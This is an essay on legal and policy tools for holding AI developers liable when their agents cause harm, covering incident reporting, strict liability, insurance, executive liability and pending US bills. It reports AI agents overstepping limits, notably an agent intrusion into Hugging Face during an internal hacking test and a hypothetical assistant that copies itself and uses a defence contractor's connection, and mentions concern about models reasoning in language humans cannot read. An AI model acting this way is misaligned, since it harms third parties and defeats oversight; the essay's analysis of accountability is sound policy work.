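When an AI agent causes harm, outsiders rarely have documents like those in the Toyota case, so some proposals would help them trace the harm to a company. Others would make it easier to bring and win a case, or would raise the penalty and make sure somebody pays it. These proposals depend on one another, because a large fine does little to deter a company that doesn't expect to be caught.

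### Tracing the harm

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that current law does not require AI companies to report when somebody hacks or exploits their most advanced models, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, 2026). But California requires large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require them to do so within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

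California's definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it may not cover a break-in that only takes up the victim's staff time. The reports go to a state office and are exempt from public records requests. A rule designed to help victims would cover any break-in and require the company to tell the computers' owner.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that followed the Hugging Face intrusion, would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. They would also have to preserve forensic records, including activity data and the model itself, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Penalties could reach $20m a day. At that rate, penalties for the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare incident and its message to Services Australia would total $580m.

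A company that must report what it finds may prefer not to look. Suppose that reporting an intrusion leads to $10m in damages for certain, while outsiders would discover half of all unreported intrusions. If *F* is the extra penalty for concealment, staying silent costs on average:

0.5 × ($10m + *F*)

Reporting is cheaper only if *F* exceeds $10m. If outsiders would discover just one intrusion in ten, *F* must exceed $90m. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation, $1m, is far too small in either case.

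Even a large penalty for concealment would not affect a company that never checks its records, so the law would also have to require regular checks. Leniency can also encourage disclosure. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, has asked whether similar safe harbours should protect companies that disclose AI incidents. Such a rule could waive the public penalty without affecting the victim's claim for damages.

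Investigators also need the agent's records. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the AI testing group Apollo Research, recommended at the Senate hearing preserving each agent's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. He also warned that within 12 months models might develop a language that humans cannot understand. Records of an agent's commands and network connections would still show what it did.

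The Tesla case shows why the company should not hold the only copy of the logs. Developers will object that complete logs contain trade secrets and users' private data. They could instead give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each log, which reveals nothing about the contents but would expose any later change to the file.

### Getting cases to court

If the direct victim doesn't want to sue, the law can let someone else sue instead. LASST's case depends on whether its own staff costs count as an injury. A legislature could remove that doubt by giving public interest groups an explicit right to sue over AI intrusions.

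Laws that let private parties sue can be abused. Before California voters tightened the state's Unfair Competition Law in 2004, a Beverly Hills firm called the Trevor Law Group used it to sue large numbers of garages and restaurants over minor violations, then offered to drop the claims for a few thousand dollars each. The federal Clean Water Act has better safeguards. A citizen must give 60 days' notice before suing a polluter, and cannot sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the case. Any penalty goes to the Treasury, so there is little profit in suing over minor violations, although the court can make the polluter pay the citizen's legal costs.

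Plaintiffs under that act still need an injury of their own, such as no longer being able to swim in the river, because the Constitution requires one in federal court. A state would therefore have to give uninjured groups the right to sue, and they would have to sue in that state's courts.

Public enforcers do not have this problem, but they have limited staff and powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have harmed consumers, according to *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of New York Times reporting. Some of the experts Johnson interviewed thought the FTC could treat hacking by agents as an unfair or deceptive practice. However, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. It has to obtain an order and wait for the company to break it.

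The EU pays for some of its supervision of large online platforms by charging them a levy, capped at 0.05% of their global net income. A similar levy could fund investigators who understand AI agents, though it should be based on revenue rather than income, since some leading developers have made large losses. An agency that depends on fees from an industry may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. Setting the rate in legislation, so that companies cannot bargain over it, would reduce that risk.

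### Winning without proof of carelessness

Ohm told the senators that any long report on the Hugging Face intrusion would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, similarly argued that existing law may hold nobody responsible when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted.

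Strict liability would close much of this gap in civil cases. Ohm urged Congress to adopt it for AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted a bill that would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

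Strict liability also affects whether a company runs a risky test at all. Suppose a test is worth $1m to the developer but, even with every reasonable precaution, causes an average of $2m in harm to outsiders. Under negligence, a developer that takes those precautions owes nothing, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $2m, so it cancels the test.

It is difficult to decide which harms to include. A developer that had to pay for all the harm a customer did with its model would be insuring the customer's crimes. Legislators could limit the rule to a list of acts, such as entering a computer without permission, deleting a stranger's data or moving a stranger's money. They could exempt cases in which a user ordered the act and bypassed the developer's safeguards to make the model do it. Hugging Face would still have a claim, because no outside user was involved.

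The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, would instead limit the rule by the size of the harm. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, treats frontier AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity, like blasting, when it causes a catastrophe. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and only the few companies that train or control the most advanced models would be liable. The cleanup at Hugging Face was surely too small to count as a catastrophe, so the bill would not have helped there. A companion bill on product liability would void contracts in which a frontier developer passes its liability to another business, which matters because a rich developer can often dictate terms to smaller customers.

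### Making the sanction large enough

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil also argues that courts should deter harms no company could pay for by awarding punitive damages after a smaller accident if the same conduct risked an uninsurable catastrophe. Unlike the damages multiplier, which makes up for past harms that never reached court, this award would make up for a future harm that no court could remedy.

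Take the earlier example of a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $10bn. Suppose the same carelessness has a 20% chance of causing a small accident first. The punitive award for the accident would be:

$10bn ÷ 0.2 = $50bn

The company now expects to pay 0.2 × $50bn, or $10bn, so it will buy a $5bn precaution that prevents both events. A company worth $1.75 trillion could probably raise $50bn, and the courts would still be able to make it pay.

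But nobody can measure the 1-in-1,000 chance. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the right award is only $5bn. Weil's supporters can fairly reply that ignoring the risk treats it as zero. The constitutional limit is a more serious obstacle. If the small accident did $10m of damage, a $50bn award would be 5,000 times the compensation. A statute might help a little, because the Supreme Court compares punitive awards with the civil penalties legislatures set for similar conduct, but a multiple of 5,000 would still be very hard to defend.

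Regulators can impose large fines without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of global turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). New York's law, which applies to large frontier developers with revenue above $500m, caps the penalty for a first violation at a fixed $1m.

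| Annual revenue | EU maximum | New York maximum, first violation | New York maximum as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over $500m | €15m | $1m | 0.2% |
| $1bn | $30m | $1m | 0.1% |
| $30bn | $900m | $1m | 0.003% |
| $400bn | $12bn | $1m | 0.00025% |

New York's maximum penalty is therefore most severe for the smallest company the law covers. Companies can be fined up to $3m for later violations, but that makes little difference to the larger companies.

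European regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2bn in 2023, about 1% of its turnover, under a law that allows up to 4%. Polinsky and Shavell argue that penalties based on wealth act as a tax on size. Their argument applies to a fine that automatically takes 3% of turnover, but it has less force against a 3% ceiling, because the regulator can still base each fine on the harm and the chance of detection. Without a high ceiling, the regulator could not do that for a rich company.

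### Making sure somebody can pay

Compulsory insurance matters most for small deployers and for harms that exceed a large developer's assets. Suppose a start-up with $5m has a one-in-ten chance of causing $100m of harm unless it spends $3m on a precaution. Without insurance, it can lose only its $5m, an expected loss of $0.5m, so it skips the precaution. If the law makes it buy $100m of cover, a fair premium is $10m without the precaution and almost nothing with it, so the start-up has good reason to spend the $3m.

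This works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place. Otherwise, insurance may make matters worse, because a company takes less care when someone else will pay (moral hazard). Trout lists the tools insurers use against this, including deductibles, premiums that reflect each customer's risk, monitoring, and refusing to cover companies that ignore safety standards. Insurers have sometimes used these tools well, but in other cases they have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

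Trout therefore opposes requiring developers to insure against every AI risk, and proposes that a few major developers insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Members of a mutual help pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to insist on safety. The rules would exclude pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because the risk would stay within the company's own group. Trout also found that insurance regulates companies best when the law assigns liability clearly, without a dispute over fault.

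American nuclear power already has a similar system. Each reactor operator must buy private insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident exceeds it, which makes roughly $16bn available. In return, the law limits what the industry owes. AI developers would probably ask for a limit too, and victims of the worst accidents would then depend on the government.

Private insurers have been moving away from AI risks. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use such exclusions at the time. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. If the law required companies to buy cover that nobody sells, it would amount to a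 ban, so a government might have to help create an insurer or cover the largest losses itself. Some states, including California, also forbid companies to insure against punitive damages, so ordinary insurance could not pay the awards Weil wants there.

### Reaching the people who decide

A manager who saves $3m by skipping a precaution does not pay the later judgment. Personal liability would change that. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, has said that executives might even go to prison if their agents do damage, according to 葉. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued in September 2026 that enforcers already had the authority to hold chief executives responsible for dangerous or defective products.

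American food and drug law can already hold executives criminally liable without proof of intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 after rats contaminated food in a Baltimore warehouse. He had not contaminated the food himself, but he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and did not ensure that someone did.

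Critics of executive liability fear that it will punish whoever is easiest to blame and discourage capable people from taking safety jobs. Britain's rules for banks partly address these fears. Since 2016, they have required senior managers to sign statements of what they are responsible for, so a bank cannot choose a culprit after something goes wrong. A law could likewise require an AI company to name the executive who approves each hacking test with reduced safeguards. That would make it harder to leave the blame with a junior engineer, as it was left with the safety driver in Tempe.

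Insurance can spare executives the cost of personal liability. After the 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for neglecting safety oversight. The directors settled for $237.5m, and their insurers paid. A law meant to penalize executives personally would have to bar companies and insurers from paying some or all of the penalty.

An injunction directly restricts what a company does, and being rich doesn't make that restriction easier to bear. California's freeway ban on Waymo restricted the company in the same way. But a judge may struggle to decide which safeguards are adequate, and an order to stop developing models, like the one Florida wants, could greatly harm users and customers. A court could instead forbid one type of test until an independent expert has approved how it will be contained.

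In September 2026, senators were negotiating an alternative that would give these decisions to a government department. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also stop the release of unsafe models. The power to block releases alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during an internal test before any release.

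### A company run by AI agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story about a user who asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and works with agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then, some of the AI agents no longer exist. The user barely knows what happened, and no company accepts responsibility.

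One proposal is a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its agents would have to present the A-corp's secure digital certificate to sign a contract or spend its money, and every certified act would be traceable to a registered human owner.

The A-corp would also give the agents something to lose. Agents need computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would own the money that buys it. If it had to pay damages, its agents would be less able to pursue their goals. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents in charge to take precautions for that reason, whether or not they care about the law. This would work only if the agents plan ahead and respond to costs, and a judgment would do little to deter an agent that exists only for a short test.

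The law that created A-corps would determine whether limited liability protected their owners. Shareholders in an ordinary company can lose only what they invested. Arbel and colleagues would allow owners to be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted. Careful owners might still be protected, and a victim would have to prove that an owner had been careless. Without further rules, a rich company could put each dangerous agent in an A-corp with almost no assets, much as the New York taxi owner divided his cabs among ten companies. Legislators could prevent this by requiring minimum assets or insurance at registration, and by keeping the developer liable for its model.

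Certificates also do not help when an agent breaks into a server with a stolen password, because it does not need to show one to anyone. They suit contracts and payments, where the other party can refuse to deal with an agent that has none. Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary registration will be enough, but even a compulsory register would identify a hacking agent only if something else, such as the data centre's records, connected the intrusion to an A-corp.

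### The bills in Congress

At the September hearing, Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that several senators from both parties supported civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. The next day, Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

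One bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The operator of an AI agent would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The developer would be liable if it did not put reasonable safeguards in place even though it knew or should have known that the agent could hack. Both would face criminal and civil liability, and state attorneys general could enforce the law alongside the federal government.

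Under the developer's test, the dispute in a case like OpenAI's would be over whether the containment was reasonable, because a company that runs a hacking benchmark obviously knows that its agents can hack. Prosecutors would no longer have to find someone who wanted the break-in. But a developer could be convicted of a crime for something close to ordinary carelessness, which American law usually leaves to civil courts. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's computer crime policy work on cybersecurity, told Johnson that it was unclear whether changing the statute would help, because such laws are supposed to apply regardless of the technology used.

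Other bills would weaken liability or override state law.

| Proposal | Main effect | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents | Announced 1 October 2026; press reports describe it as introduced |
| CLAIM Act | Liability for developers even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability for developers and deployers | Introduced in the Senate, 29 September 2025 |
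| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports, preserved records and daily penalties | House bill, July 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal standards for securing agents | House bill, September 2026 |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Duty to prevent harm; override of state AI laws | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Three-year override of state laws on developing models | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
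| Senator Lummis's bill | Liability shield for tools that licensed professionals use | Introduced June 2025 |

As of early December 2026, there were no reports that Congress had passed any of these bills. Any that have not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The Lummis shield would protect a developer only if a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional used its product and the developer had published a description of the model and its key design specifications, according to PYMNTS. Unlike a professional, who can check an AI system's advice before relying on it, the owner of a server has no chance to check an agent that breaks in.

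The Great American AI Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model but not laws on its use or deployment, ArcaMax reports. That could leave it unclear whether an internal test counts as development or use, since the developer is using the model in order to develop it. The Senate draft would override state AI laws more generally. Depending on its final wording, it could remove California's bar on the autonomy defence, but the state's general hacking law would be more likely to survive.

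The White House says it prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force told developers on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not say what would happen if they didn't. Yet The Fulcrum reports that a federal policy framework from earlier in the year opposed making developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and warned Congress against open-ended liability. The two positions are compatible if developers are liable only for what their agents do unprompted. Existing law would then have to cover those acts, and criminal law often seems not to, because of its intent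 requirement.

### The case against wider liability

Wider liability could make companies more secretive about research as well as incidents. The ExploitGym paper, which OpenAI co-authored, is now some of the best evidence that the company could have foreseen what its agents would do. A cautious lawyer might advise another company not to publish such research. For a similar reason, American courts generally do not let accident victims use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. Legislators could protect published safety research in the same way, though victims would lose valuable evidence.

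Liability can also drive useful producers out of a market. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led several American manufacturers to stop making it. Congress, worried about shortages, created a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault and keeps most claims away from the manufacturers. A small tax on each dose pays for it. A similar fund could pay the victims of AI agents quickly, but unless each developer's contribution reflected its safety record, a careless company would pay no more than a careful one.

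Legal costs are especially hard on small AI developers, which cannot spread them over many products. Ball, who drafted a proposed federal statute, argues that a patchwork of state rules on building models hurts start-ups and open-source communities in particular. The draft would still leave ordinary common-law liability in place. Future of Life Institute (2026) answers the concern by exempting start-ups, university researchers, deployers and users from its strict liability bill. The exemption protects small firms but prevents people they seriously harm from suing them under the bill, which is defensible only while the most dangerous models are controlled by a few companies.

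Republican senators at the September hearing worried more about China. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both said the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Liability adds costs, and an American victim would have trouble collecting from a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States, so the burden would fall mainly on domestic companies. But the harm costs money either way, and without liability American victims pay for it, which subsidises the developers' competition with China.

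Courts may also be poor at judging technical precautions. In testimony to senators, the Institute for Law & AI warned that courts may respond slowly, penalise the wrong actors and leave victims without compensation, because they can consider only the case before them. They also judge precautions after the accident. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24% of participants deciding in advance thought a city should pay for a flood precaution, while 57% of those told that a flood had occurred thought the city had been negligent not to take it.

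Official standards would give judges a firmer test to apply. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write them for organisations that use AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Large companies would try to influence those standards, and AI may change faster than officials can revise them. Judges should therefore treat compliance as evidence of care, not proof of it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they would have known about with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.
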